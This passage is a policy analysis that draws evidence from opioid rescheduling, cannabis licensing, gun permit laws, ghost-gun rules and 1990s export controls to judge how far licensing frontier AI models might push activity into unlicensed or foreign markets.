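In October 2014 the US Drug Enforcement Administration moved medicines that combine hydrocodone with another painkiller from Schedule III of the controlled-drug list to the stricter Schedule II. These were then the opioids that American doctors prescribed most. The change narrowed the grounds for prescribing them and ended automatic repeat prescriptions. Prescriptions fell by 26% between June 2013 and June 2015.

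Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids*, looked for the missing customers on cryptomarkets, illegal shopping sites that hide their users' identities and take payment in cryptocurrency. Their software copied 31 of these sites, typically every two weeks, between September 2013 and July 2016. The sites do not publish sales figures, so the researchers counted reviews, which buyers leave for roughly 71% of purchases. They analyzed nearly three million recent transactions.

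By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7% of drug sales by American sellers on darknet markets. The study's model estimated that the share would have been 6.7% without the rule change (95% confidence interval 3.7% to 9.6%). After the change, the share grew by about four percentage points a year. Sales by sellers outside the United States showed no comparable growth, and neither did American sales of prescription sedatives, steroids or stimulants. These comparisons make it less likely that opioid sales grew simply because darknet shopping had become more popular. Purchases also rose before listings did, which is consistent with sellers responding to demand.

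The figures are shares, so they do not measure how many patients went to the darknet. Heroin and other illegal opioids had been gaining share among American sellers before the rule change and lost some afterwards, though that reversal was barely statistically significant. Some of the growth in prescription opioids could therefore have come from existing darknet customers who switched drugs. The researchers also could not see where buyers lived. They assumed most customers of American sellers were American, because international parcels take longer and customs officers may seize them.

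The mix of drugs sold also changed. Fentanyl was the least popular of four prescription opioids on the American part of these sites in the three months before the rule, and the second most popular by July 2016. Hydrocodone's share hardly moved. Martin and colleagues see this as consistent with the iron law of prohibition, and suggest that people who came looking for hydrocodone then found stronger drugs on the same sites. But they had no estimate of how far fentanyl would have spread without the rule, and it was entering the American heroin supply in the same period. Other studies they cite found that some patients switched to weaker opioids.

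The researchers did not measure total use or total deaths, so it is unclear whether the one-quarter drop in prescriptions prevented more harm than the darknet added. A systematic review described in *The impact of codeine rescheduling on non-opioid analgesic use* found mixed results from the hydrocodone rule, with some reduction in hydrocodone use but more prescribing of other opioids.

### Codeine in Australia

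Australia made all codeine products prescription-only in February 2018, after announcing the change in December 2016. Pharmacies had previously sold low-strength codeine without a prescription. Critics expected patients to overwhelm doctors' surgeries or turn to stronger drugs.

Neither happened on a large scale. National sales of low-strength codeine fell by 87%, and sales of stronger codeine did not rise. Monthly calls to the New South Wales poisons line about intentional codeine overdoses fell by about half, with no increase in calls about other opioids.

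Hospital records from Brisbane provide similar evidence. *Rescheduling codeine‐containing analgesics reduced codeine‐related hospital presentations* (Harris, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) counted people who came to one large hospital after deliberate self-poisoning or recreational use.

| Product involved | Cases in the year before | Cases in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Codeine below 30 mg, newly prescription-only | 111 | 17 |
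| Codeine at 30 mg, already prescription-only | 52 | 60 |
| Other opioids | 185 | 178 |

Total poisonings at the hospital rose by 13%, so a general decline cannot explain the fall. Codeine cases had also been increasing before the change. Some patients may have gone to other hospitals, but that would not easily explain why only poisonings from the newly restricted products fell so sharply. Severe poisoning was too rare in both years to show an effect on deaths.

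*Impact of codeine rescheduling on prescribing of codeine and other opioids* (Cangadis‐Douglass, Xia and colleagues, 2024) examined records from 464 general practices in the state of Victoria. Immediately after the restriction, the number of patients with codeine prescriptions rose by 76 per 10,000, relative to other opioids, then declined to about its earlier level over two years. Prescribing of other opioids did not increase. The temporary rise probably came from people who had been buying codeine over the counter and now asked a doctor for it, and so moved to a more closely supervised part of the legal market.

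Codeine remained legally available by prescription after the change, but patients in wealthier areas were more likely than those in poorer ones to get prescriptions. The records cannot show whether anyone bought codeine illegally. But if many heavy users had moved to stronger street opioids, the poisons calls and the Brisbane cases should have increased.

People might have replaced codeine with large doses of ordinary painkillers, which carry their own risks. Sales data suggested that Australians bought more paracetamol and ibuprofen after the change. But *The impact of codeine rescheduling on non-opioid analgesic use*, which followed people who regularly took codeine, found that they were taking lower doses of both after 12 months than before. Codeine may still be an unusual success, since a global review cited in the study found that tighter controls can reduce a medicine's use but that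 people commonly take more of something else.

### How producers adapt

Purdue's reformulation showed how users respond, because no other company could supply the original pill. In most markets, producers respond too. According to research that Alpert and colleagues summarise, American controls on the chemicals used to make methamphetamine affected its price only in the short term, because producers switched to chemicals the rules did not cover. The closest parallel in AI is a developer that changes its training method when a rule restricts one input.

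Sellers can also exploit differences between jurisdictions. Before the state's crackdown in 2010 and 2011, Florida's pill mills sold opioids to visitors from other states. Alpert and colleagues point out that dealers could likewise bring pills from states with looser rules into a state that monitors its own pharmacies. Even if a restriction cuts local supply, users may then get the same drug from a more distant supplier.

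### Licensed cannabis and its illegal rivals

The opioid restrictions tightened a legal supply, but California and Canada opened licensed markets for recreational cannabis in 2018, when illegal sellers already had the customers. As with Swedish gambling, a large illegal share of the market is therefore not evidence that licensing drove lawful businesses underground.

About 60% of the cannabis that Californians consume comes from unlicensed sources, according to Cannabis Business Times' *60% of Cannabis Consumed in California Comes From Unregulated Market*. MJBizDaily's *Legal California cannabis production increases by double digits, report says* puts consumption at about 3.8 million pounds a year and licensed production at 1.4 million. Unlicensed growers produce about 11.4 million pounds, although the California State Assembly's *2024 Market Report Briefing* (2025) gives a range of 7.0 to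 16.3 million. At the 11.4 million estimate, licensed growers account for only about 11% of the state's production. Most of the unlicensed crop leaves the state.

These estimates all come from ERA Economics' *California Cannabis Market Outlook 2024*, which the state's cannabis regulator commissioned. Nobody can count illegal crops directly, so the consumption figures are probably a better guide than the production figures, which have a very wide range.

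Illegal marijuana growers sell across state lines, but federal law prevents licensed growers from doing so. ERA Economics concluded that this ban helps the illegal market, according to Marijuana Moment's *Federal Ban On Interstate Marijuana Commerce Helps The Illicit Market*. A grower with buyers in other states may expect more revenue without a licence than with one, and might not join the legal market even if the licence were free and carried no taxes. An AI licence that forbade sales to large foreign markets would create a similar incentive to operate without one.

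Taxes, fees and other regulatory costs make licensed cannabis expensive to produce, according to the California Department of Cannabis Control's *California Cannabis Market Outlook Executive Summary* (2025). Cities and counties can also ban cannabis shops, which leaves some residents without a licensed seller nearby. The campaign group California NORML reported from a legislative hearing that the number of licences fell by 18% and the value of retail sales fell by 4.4%, while the number of units sold rose by 5.2%. The two sales figures imply that the average price per unit fell by about 9%.

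Californians were buying more legal cannabis while the number of licences shrank. The regulator's *Health of the Cannabis Industry* (2025) describes steady growth in the legal share of sales since 2018. That growth serves the state's aim of moving customers into the licensed market, but businesses with fixed compliance costs are under pressure from falling prices. Some former licence holders may have merged or closed, and the licence count doesn't show how many carried on illegally. According to a background paper for the California State Senate, it is difficult to assess confidently how much of the industry's trouble comes from state taxes.

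Canada's licensed market has done much better than California's. Canadians spent an estimated C$6.72 billion on cannabis in the year to September 2022, and 78% of that (C$5.23 billion) went to legal sources, according to *Transitions to legal cannabis markets* (2025). This share of spending is not directly comparable with California's share of consumption, because if illegal cannabis is cheaper, it makes up a larger share of the quantity than of the spending. But Canadian consumers in a separate survey also reported getting 78% of their cannabis from legal sources, according to Business of Cannabis' *Overwhelming Majority (80%) of Canadian Cannabis Now Sourced from Legal Distributors*.

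The Government of British Columbia's *B.C. Cannabis Legal Market Strategy* (2026) warns that cannabis buyers cannot always tell which sellers are licensed, a problem Swedish gamblers also face. About 70% of buyers in its surveys used only legal sources, and about 30% bought at least some cannabis illegally. These figures are shares of buyers, not of the amount bought.

Canada's licensed cannabis suppliers won most of the market while giving up a large part of the retail price to governments, so low taxation does not explain their success. Governments earned 45 cents of every dollar that Canadians spent on legal cannabis in the year to March 2025, according to Statistics Canada's *Alcohol and cannabis sales in Canada, April 2024 to March 2025*. That may include profits from government-owned wholesalers and shops as well as taxes.

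The price customers paid seems to have mattered more. Mugglehead's *Canada's regulated cannabis market has largely overtaken the illicit sector* reports that, in a survey of nearly 2,700 regular users, falling prices in licensed shops were an important reason for avoiding illegal sellers. Canada also legalised cannabis nationally, so its licensed producers, unlike California's, can sell beyond their own region. Canadian growers therefore lack one of the main reasons Californian growers have for staying unlicensed, though no study here isolates the effect of that difference.

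### Why some restrictions displaced more than others

OxyContin users had an almost perfect legal substitute in generic oxycodone, which contained the same drug without the barrier to crushing. Purdue was the only maker of abuse-resistant oxycodone until 2016, and other companies could increase their sales as OxyContin's fell. The nearest AI equivalent would be a regulator withdrawing one company's model while its competitors still offer the same dangerous ability. Australia's codeine rule, by contrast, covered every manufacturer of low-strength products at once, which left no similar pill on the pharmacy shelf.

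People turn to a substitute only if they want it enough to accept its cost and risk. Australians could still have bought heroin or asked for stronger prescription opioids, but most codeine customers apparently did not. Many had probably wanted relief from a headache or back pain. Some were dependent, though. Cangadis-Douglass and colleagues report that in 2017, 4.2% of Australians receiving medication for opioid dependence named codeine as their main problem drug. People who crushed OxyContin for a rapid high had a much stronger reason to look for a substitute, because the hard-to-crush version took away that high.

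The same difference could exist among AI users, so the few whom a restriction pushed into unregulated channels might include most of the dangerous ones. A rule that requires a little extra effort from everyone is most useful against impulsive misuse, such as self-poisoning with medicine kept at home.

Seeing a doctor was a small burden compared with the risks of street opioids, and Australians had more than a year's notice of the change. But hydrocodone patients could also still get prescriptions, and darknet sales rose anyway. Keeping a legal route open therefore helps, but users may not take it. It probably works best when the wait is short and most honest applicants succeed. Legal and illegal cannabis are much the same, so customers compare price and convenience more directly, and licensed sellers can win them back by lowering prices.

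Enforcement is the hardest influence to judge, because in none of these studies did it vary while everything else stayed constant. Selling heroin was a serious crime throughout the period, yet heroin deaths tripled. Purdue's change took effect in every pharmacy without any police work, and Australian pharmacies that ignored the codeine rule risked losing their right to trade. California's authorities have a much harder job, because they must find growers who never applied for a licence, have customers in other states and together produce about eight times as much as the licensed industry.

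## How gun licensing affects the illegal gun market

The illegal gun trade in the United States gets most of its guns from the licensed trade. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, anyone in the business of selling guns needs a federal licence, and since 1994 licensed dealers have had to check whether each buyer may legally own a gun. The check normally takes minutes. If the authorities haven't finished it after three business days, the sale can go ahead, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. Federal law doesn't require a check when one private owner sells to another, but 21 states and the District of Columbia require one for most private handgun sales.

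Some states also license buyers through permit-to-purchase laws, which require a person to get a permit from the authorities before buying a handgun. A licence for AI developers would resemble the dealer's licence, while the buyer's permit is closer to the identity checks an AI company might make before selling access to a powerful model. The permit laws are a useful comparison because states introduced them when people could already get guns without a permit.

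### From legal sale to illegal owner

The vast majority of trafficked guns start out in a licensed dealer's stock, according to *The Supply Side of Violence*, a report by Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws. Yet few criminals buy directly from a dealer. Cook and Ludwig's *Transactions Costs in the Underground Gun Market* attributes this largely to the background check, which most criminals would fail. They get guns from relatives, acquaintances and street sellers instead.

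Some of those guns come from straw purchases, in which a person who can pass the check buys for someone who can't. Thieves supply others. More than a million guns were reported stolen between 2017 and 2021, over 95% of them from private citizens, according to *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the federal gun laws. Private owners also sell guns second-hand, and some people regularly deal in guns without the required licence. Unlicensed dealing featured in about 41% of ATF's trafficking investigations from the same years, according to its *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis*. Corrupt licensed dealers had become a less common source.

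When police recover a gun, ATF can use its serial number to follow it from the maker to the dealer and the first retail buyer. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* covers about 825,000 guns that the agency traced to a buyer in 2022 and 2023. Police found 13% with the original buyer and 56% with somebody else, and the rest had no known possessor. Among guns with a known possessor, about four in five had changed hands. A trace normally ends at the first retail sale, so ATF cannot tell from it whether a gun was stolen, bought through a straw purchase or lawfully resold.

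Of the 2.3 million guns that ATF traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2023, 28% turned up in a different state from the one where a dealer had sold them. In 2022 and 2023, the median time since the last known retail sale was four years for guns that had crossed a state line and 2.1 years for those that had not. ATF treats an interval under three years as a possible sign of trafficking. The longer interval for guns that had crossed a state line suggests that many move between states slowly, perhaps after several owners or when an owner moves.

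ATF found that guns moved from states with looser gun laws to states with stricter ones. Georgia was the largest source of trafficked guns in 2022, according to *ATF Publishes New Crime Gun Tracing Data for 2022*, an article on Everytown's news site, The Smoking Gun. States with looser laws can therefore weaken a stricter state's law by supplying its buyers, much as Florida's pill mills once supplied other states with opioids. The national figure of 28% probably understates the problem for strict states, because it includes states where buyers have little reason to look elsewhere.

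The limits of trace data affect all these figures. Police choose which guns to submit for tracing, and not every traced gun was used in a crime. Asher (2026) reports in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story* that only about one trace in ten follows a violent crime.

### Permit laws in Connecticut and Missouri

Connecticut adopted its permit law in 1995. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of research methods, describes a study that compared the state with a "synthetic" Connecticut, a weighted blend of other states chosen to resemble the real one before the law changed. The researchers drew on 39 states without a similar law and on homicide records from 1984 to 2005. They estimated that the law cut gun homicide by 40%.

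The researchers ran the usual placebo tests, repeating the calculation for states that passed no law to see how often an equally large gap appears by chance. But the estimate rests on one state in a decade when crime was falling across the country, and it depends on how the researchers built the blend. According to the review, they did not explain how they chose the characteristics on which to match the states. When they simply compared Connecticut's change over time with the change elsewhere, gun homicide still fell, but by less.

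Research by Daniel Webster's group at Johns Hopkins University linked Missouri's 2007 repeal of its gun permit law to a rise of roughly a quarter in gun homicides. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws*, which studied suicides among adolescents and young adults, shows how hard it is to find a fair comparison for the state. Its synthetic control matched Missouri's gun suicides fairly well before the repeal. But young adults' suicides by other means had already risen above the control in 2006, which a gun permit law would not explain.

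*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* compared how homicide changed within many states after their laws changed. States with permit laws again had lower gun homicide. According to the study, this does not establish causation. Cause and effect could run the other way, because states where gun homicide is already low or falling may be more willing to pass a permit law.

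Studies agree more on the direction of the effect than on its size. Gun homicide counts include killings with illegal guns, so they already reflect any harm from people who evaded the permit. If everyone the permit stopped had bought a gun on the street instead, gun homicide should not have fallen. Even a 10% fall would mean that displacement had stayed below the break-even point.

### Why illegal guns were hard to find in Chicago

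One reason a permit might work is that buying a gun illegally is harder than people assume. *Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) examines a poor, high-crime community on Chicago's South Side. Chicago had banned most handguns since 1982 and had almost no legal gun shops. Sudhir Venkatesh, one of the four researchers, interviewed several hundred people in the community, including gang members, thieves, gun brokers and young people who owned guns.

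Young gun owners with no gang ties paid $250 to $400, mostly for low-quality pistols that sold legally online for $50 to $100. Local brokers charged $30 to $50 to arrange a sale, and 30% to 40% of their attempts failed. Sometimes the supplier had no gun, the two sides couldn't agree where to meet, or the broker suspected the customer was an undercover police officer. Of 17 regular thieves, only one said they could find a gun in less than a week. Ammunition was even harder to get. One young man paid $50 for ten bullets, when the same money would have bought 500 rounds in a shop.

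Cook and colleagues attributed these difficulties to a market that was both illegal and thin, with few buyers and sellers. In a thin but legal market, such as the one for antique dolls, buyers and sellers can find each other on eBay. When an illegal market has many participants, customers learn where to buy and sellers have a reputation to protect. Illegal gun sellers in Chicago had neither advantage. The researchers estimated that the community saw at most 1,400 illegal gun sales a year, compared with at least 200,000 cocaine sales. The gun figure is rough because they based it on sales reported by five brokers.

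A modest barrier has a larger effect in a thin market, where each buyer knows few sellers. Suppose a buyer knows ten possible sellers, each with a 5% chance of having a gun for sale that day. The buyer has a 40% chance of finding a gun, which drops to 23% if a new rule frightens off half the sellers. For a buyer who knew 100 sellers, the chance would drop only from 99% to 92%. When a seller leaves a thin market, fewer customers bother to search, which also makes the market less attractive to the remaining sellers.

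Cook and colleagues attributed Chicago's thin illegal gun market more to low gun ownership and policing than to the city's handgun ban, which had not reduced ownership from its already low level. Police tolerated a good deal of drug dealing but cracked down on any gang they linked to a gun. Gang leaders had the contacts to sell guns, but the profit was small and selling them would put their drug income at risk, so they mostly declined.

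Well-connected people had less trouble getting a gun. Among the young gun owners without gang ties, 40% had got theirs from a relative. Straw purchases from nearby shops seem to have been uncommon. The researchers took recent purchases by women in the surrounding county as a marker of them, and only about 2% of the guns that police confiscated in the area fit that pattern. They suggested that residents rarely left their neighbourhood, and that a dealer's duty to record the buyer's identity may also have put people off.

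Venkatesh's interviewees were not a random sample, and the study predates much of today's online trade. ATF now lists online marketplaces and social media among the places where traffickers find customers. Both make it easier for strangers to meet, but buyers and sellers must still decide whom to trust. A survey of arrestees in 22 cities gave the Chicago findings some wider support, since many elsewhere also reported difficulty getting a gun.

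### Home-made guns and the 2022 rule

Home-made guns let buyers avoid both dealers and brokers. Most have no serial number, so people call them ghost guns. Companies sold kits of parts online without background checks, reasoning that a kit was not yet a firearm. ATF reports that police submitted 1,629 home-made guns for tracing in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023. Some of that growth came from police learning to recognise and report them.

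The totals also include conversion devices, which make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. Subtracting them gives a different picture of the most recent year.

| Year | All home-made items traced | Conversion devices | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

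The total rose by 1% in 2023, but without the devices it fell by about 11%. Traces of all guns fell by only 1% that year. The 11% figure is rough, because ATF may have counted some complete home-made guns among the devices.

A federal rule that took effect in August 2022 probably contributed to the fall. It treated many kits as firearms, so sellers needed a dealer's licence and had to add serial numbers and run background checks. But The Trace (2025), a news site that covers gun violence, found that at least four of 12 online retailers known for selling kits still offered them. A former ATF expert thought those four were probably breaking the rule.

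Opponents challenged the rule in court, arguing that the Gun Control Act did not cover kits. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the Act covers at least some of the products the rule regulates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Howe points out in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”* that the decision left room for later challenges over particular products.

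A challenge on different grounds succeeded in August 2026, when a federal judge in Texas found that the rule's restrictions on kits violate the Second Amendment, citing a colonial tradition of home gunsmithing, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*. The judge barred ATF from enforcing the disputed provisions against the company Defense Distributed and against current or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). People may therefore be able to gain the order's protection by joining the foundation.

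Local figures mostly show a decline in ghost gun recoveries after 2021. In California, recoveries fell by more than 23% between 2021 and 2023, according to The Trace (2024). The fall began in 2022, when stricter state laws were taking effect and the federal rule had been in force for only four months. Recoveries in Los Angeles fell by about half from 2022, according to The Smoking Gun's *US Supreme Court Upholds ATF Ghost Gun Rule*. But Chicago police kept finding about 400 ghost guns a year despite a 2022 state law, according to the Chicago Tribune's *CPD recovering a steady number of ghost guns* (2025).

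New York City police seized 304 ghost guns between January and 10 August 2024, 168 in the same period of 2025 and 199 in 2026, according to *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026). The police attribute the lower numbers to enforcement, lawsuits against sellers and makers, and laws restricting shipments into the city. Because these measures coincided with the federal rule, nobody can say how much of the drop the rule caused.

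National trace data for 2024 and 2025 appeared only in 2026. Asher found that the number of traces fell slightly in both years and that the share ATF traced to a source passed 80% for the first time. Ghost guns are nearly always untraceable, so a surge in them would have lowered that share. Better record-keeping could have offset the effect of a smaller rise in ghost guns.

A drop in ghost guns does not necessarily mean fewer criminals are armed, because some people who would have bought a kit may have bought a stolen pistol instead. That would still be displacement, but police would at least have a serial number to trace.

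### 3D-printed guns

Some home production has since moved from kits to 3D printers. New York's police reported an increase in printed guns even though total ghost-gun seizures remained below their 2024 level. Michigan Public's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) reports that Everytown found a sharp rise in printed guns in records of nearly 350,000 crime guns from more than 50 cities from 2020 to 2024. Everytown also reported a steep fall in ghost-gun recoveries. These trends are consistent with a partial shift from kits to printers, but printers were also getting better and cheaper, so some of the growth in printed guns might have happened without any restriction on kits.

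Printed guns are still a small part of the problem. Ghost guns of all kinds made up about 6% of the guns that New York's police seized in roughly the first seven months of 2026, and only some of those were printed.

Regulators could control gun kits through a limited number of sellers, but 3D printers have many lawful uses and their owners need no specialised supplier. In response, New York passed a law in 2026 that could require new printers to include technology that blocks gun production, according to an Associated Press report on PBS. Virginia banned ghost guns in April. Former ATF officials who favour tighter regulation still doubt that bans will stop determined criminals, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new 'ghost gun' bans won't stop the surge*.

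### How far the comparison with AI holds

Unlike a gun, a model can be copied for almost nothing, so the frictions that Cook and colleagues found in Chicago would do little to slow the spread of a model already online. They could matter more for a stolen model that nobody has published. Its seller cannot advertise openly, and a buyer cannot easily tell whether the model is genuine or whether the seller is an undercover agent.

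Tracing a gun also depends on sales records. ATF used the records of dealers that had gone out of business to complete 46% of the trace requests it received in 2022 and 2023. A proposed change to record-keeping rules could hinder about 50,000 traces a year, according to *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons, 2026), another article on Everytown's site. An AI authority could require similar records of who trained a model and who received early access. But copies of a published file are identical, so finding one on a suspect's computer would not reveal who supplied it.

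Guns last for decades, and thieves can steal from a large stock, which was 200 million or more in the United States when Cook and colleagues wrote. Model files don't wear out either. Newer models soon outperform them, but that reduces the risk less if the danger comes from a specific ability, because the old model still has it.

AI production looks easier to control than gun production, because a person can finish a gun at home but a frontier training run is far too large for that. The nearest AI equivalent of a gun kit is an open-weight model that someone could make dangerous with a little further training. A licensing law would therefore have to settle how close to finished a model must be before the law covers it, a question that reached the Supreme Court for guns in *VanDerStok*. If the law covers only models that are already dangerous, developers could lawfully publish anything short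 of that, and others could complete the training on private computers that no regulator inspects.

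## What export controls did to encryption, satellites and nuclear goods

Export controls are a closer precedent for AI licensing than controls on drugs and guns because they have covered software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. They also apply to companies that can move work abroad. American controls in the 1990s did not keep strong encryption from foreign buyers. Stricter rules on satellites coincided with a fall in American market share, but the fall had several other possible causes. Controls on nuclear equipment probably slowed some weapons programmes and pushed others towards smugglers.

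### Licences, end users and deemed exports

Most export licensing covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a control list that gives each type of item a classification number. An exporter finds its product on the list and checks whether it needs a licence for that country and buyer. If it does, the exporter applies to officials, who can refuse and may also ask what the buyer will do with the item. Buyers of dual-use nuclear goods have to state where and how they will use them and promise not to use them for forbidden purposes, according to *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005). Military goods are on a separate munitions list, which the State Department administers under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

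If a company in California gives controlled source code to an engineer visiting from India, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to India, even though the code stays in the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce's June 2026 directive to Anthropic raised the question of whether using an AI model through an API counts as an export. The answer is unclear because API users never see the model's weights. Employees who work directly with the weights are probably receiving technology in the legal sense, so if the government put a model on the control list, its developer might need licences for some of its own researchers.

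### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

Before 1996, encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were on the munitions list, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. American companies therefore sold weaker versions abroad, including 40-bit editions of the Netscape and Microsoft web browsers. In late 1996 the Clinton administration transferred control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department and let companies export 56-bit products if they submitted a plan for building in "recovery" features, which let someone other than the user unlock the data.

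The US encryption industry warned that foreign competitors would take its customers. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) surveyed those competitors by searching the web and trade publications and by asking specialists on mailing lists. It found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, most of them with keys of 112 bits or more. On average, the foreign products were about as good as American ones.

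These figures are better evidence of what foreign buyers could get than of how fast the foreign industry was growing. The researchers found the 149 additional products in three weeks and thought a longer search would turn up many more, so some of the increase may reflect the search itself. They did not update the 1997 count of 963 American products. Online commerce was expanding everywhere, and they had no way to tell how many foreign products would have existed without the controls. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, also paid for part of the work. But the 167 strong products were enough to undermine the controls, because foreign buyers whom the American government wanted to keep from strong encryption could get it from many other suppliers.

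There is some evidence that customers switched. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market, according to a government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Other foreign sellers used the American rules in their advertising. An Estonian firm promised customers that its products had no "political" restrictions on key length. These advertisements show that sellers expected the rules to help them, but not how many sales they won.

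There is less evidence that development itself moved. Hoffman and colleagues reported that some American companies, including PGP, RSA and Sun, had bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad, where they could ship products under looser rules. Other American companies had financed foreign encryption firms. Hoffman and colleagues gave no figures for the staff or money involved, and they denied that the technology was "slipping away" from the United States, because the expertise already existed in many countries. Ten of the 15 designs submitted for the US government's next encryption standard came from individuals and companies abroad. The controls seem to have cost American firms some sales and led a few of them to expand overseas, but not to have driven the industry out of the country.

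The controls may also have made American products worse. In a 1996 study, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets, but that the controls may have discouraged companies from improving the security of their general-purpose software. Buyers who couldn't judge a product's strength sometimes chose foreign products labeled as strong, even if they were less secure than advertised. In terms of the break-even formula, a licensing rule can raise the harm from activity that stays inside the licensed market, even before anyone leaves it.

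### Bernstein and the end of most encryption controls

The encryption rules also applied to publishing. Daniel Bernstein, a professor who wanted to distribute encryption software he had written, sued the government, arguing that the rules violated his right to free speech. In May 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals court agreed. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules worked as a "prepublication licensing scheme", gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The majority therefore held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before it happens.

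EFF, a digital-rights group, sums up the case as a ruling that the Constitution protects source code as speech. Later in 1999, however, the court withdrew the opinion and ordered a larger panel of judges to rehear the case, according to the encyclopedia article *Bernstein v. United States*. The opinion is therefore not a binding precedent, but a developer might use its reasoning to challenge a licence requirement for publishing model weights. The developer would have to persuade a court that weights are also a form of expression, even though people can't read them like source code. Lawmakers could more easily answer the criticism of unlimited discretion, by setting clear standards, deadlines and a right of appeal.

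Neither of the two 1999 bills on encryption exports covered in the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* got beyond committee that year. The administration changed the rules itself, announcing a simpler system in September 1999 and publishing the regulations on 14 January 2000. Companies still had to submit products for review before sale and report some exports afterwards, according to the Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). The government kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

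Foreign competition, the lawsuit and industry lobbying all added pressure to loosen the controls, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The new system resembled registration and disclosure for most customers, with licensing for a few.

### Satellites without American parts

The United States has been one of the few countries to restrict exports of commercial satellites as arms. In 1996 it moved them from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's looser rules. That year a Chinese rocket failed while carrying an American-built satellite. Two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, later paid heavy fines over allegations that they had helped China investigate this failure and an earlier one, and so might have aided its missile programme. Congress responded to the allegations by putting satellites back on the munitions list in 1999.

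The restrictions also reached foreign manufacturers. A European satellite with even one American component came under American export controls, according to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. Manufacturers could avoid the controls by replacing the American parts. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*, the French company Alcatel Space adopted a policy of building "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002 and launched the first one in April 2005. Another European company, EADS, developed a satellite motor free of the controls.

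American manufacturers' share of the world satellite market fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. An official assessment in 2007, led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, concluded that export controls had encouraged competitors. Alcatel's share rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review.

Over a longer period, the decline looks less like displacement. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that the American share was already recovering by 2009. In 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list, it reached 69%, higher than before the controls. The share might have been higher still without the controls, but the recovery is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were driving the industry abroad.

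The industry's revenue figures also obscure the timing, because they count a satellite's price in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order. Most of the satellites behind the 63% figure were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when satellites were also on the munitions list. A fall in share before about 2002 would have come too early to reflect orders lost after 1999. If Alcatel's share was counted in the same way, it doubled before the company had earned anything from an ITAR-free satellite.

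American satellite manufacturers had other problems besides export controls. Satellite Today (2000) said that worldwide revenue from satellite manufacturing fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to less than $10 billion in 1999, and that it might be impossible to tell how much of the American decline was due to the controls. Then the dot-com bubble burst, two large American satellite operators went bankrupt and another cancelled a planned constellation. Europe and China also had their own military and economic reasons to build up their space industries.

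Company surveys offer more direct evidence. In the 2007 assessment, American companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of licensing problems, about 1% of the American space industry's revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security published a larger survey in 2014, covering the years 2009 to 2012. The answers, as Hoffner reports them, separate lost business from relocation:

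| Effect that companies reported | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| They avoided exporting items under ITAR | 25.7% |
| Foreign organisations designed out or avoided American products | 22.5% |
| Foreign organisations offered ITAR-free products | 19.7% |
| They changed their research spending | 10.1% |
| They moved production or research out of the United States | 1.9% |

Only 23 companies in the survey reported moving facilities, while more than ten times as many said they had passed up exports. These companies stood to gain from looser rules, which makes the low relocation figure more believable. But the survey would have missed companies that had closed, and it could not measure how much foreign competitors had grown.

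The ITAR-free satellite was also difficult to build. A State Department investigation found that the best-selling model contained American parts for which several suppliers had not obtained export licences. By 2013 its manufacturer had discontinued the line.

Congress let satellites return to the Commerce Department's list in a law for the 2013 fiscal year, and the change took effect in November 2014. The law kept the ban on sales to China, even for foreign satellites with a single American component. China had been the main market for ITAR-free satellites, so manufacturers still had their strongest reason to avoid American parts.

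### Nuclear suppliers before and after 1974

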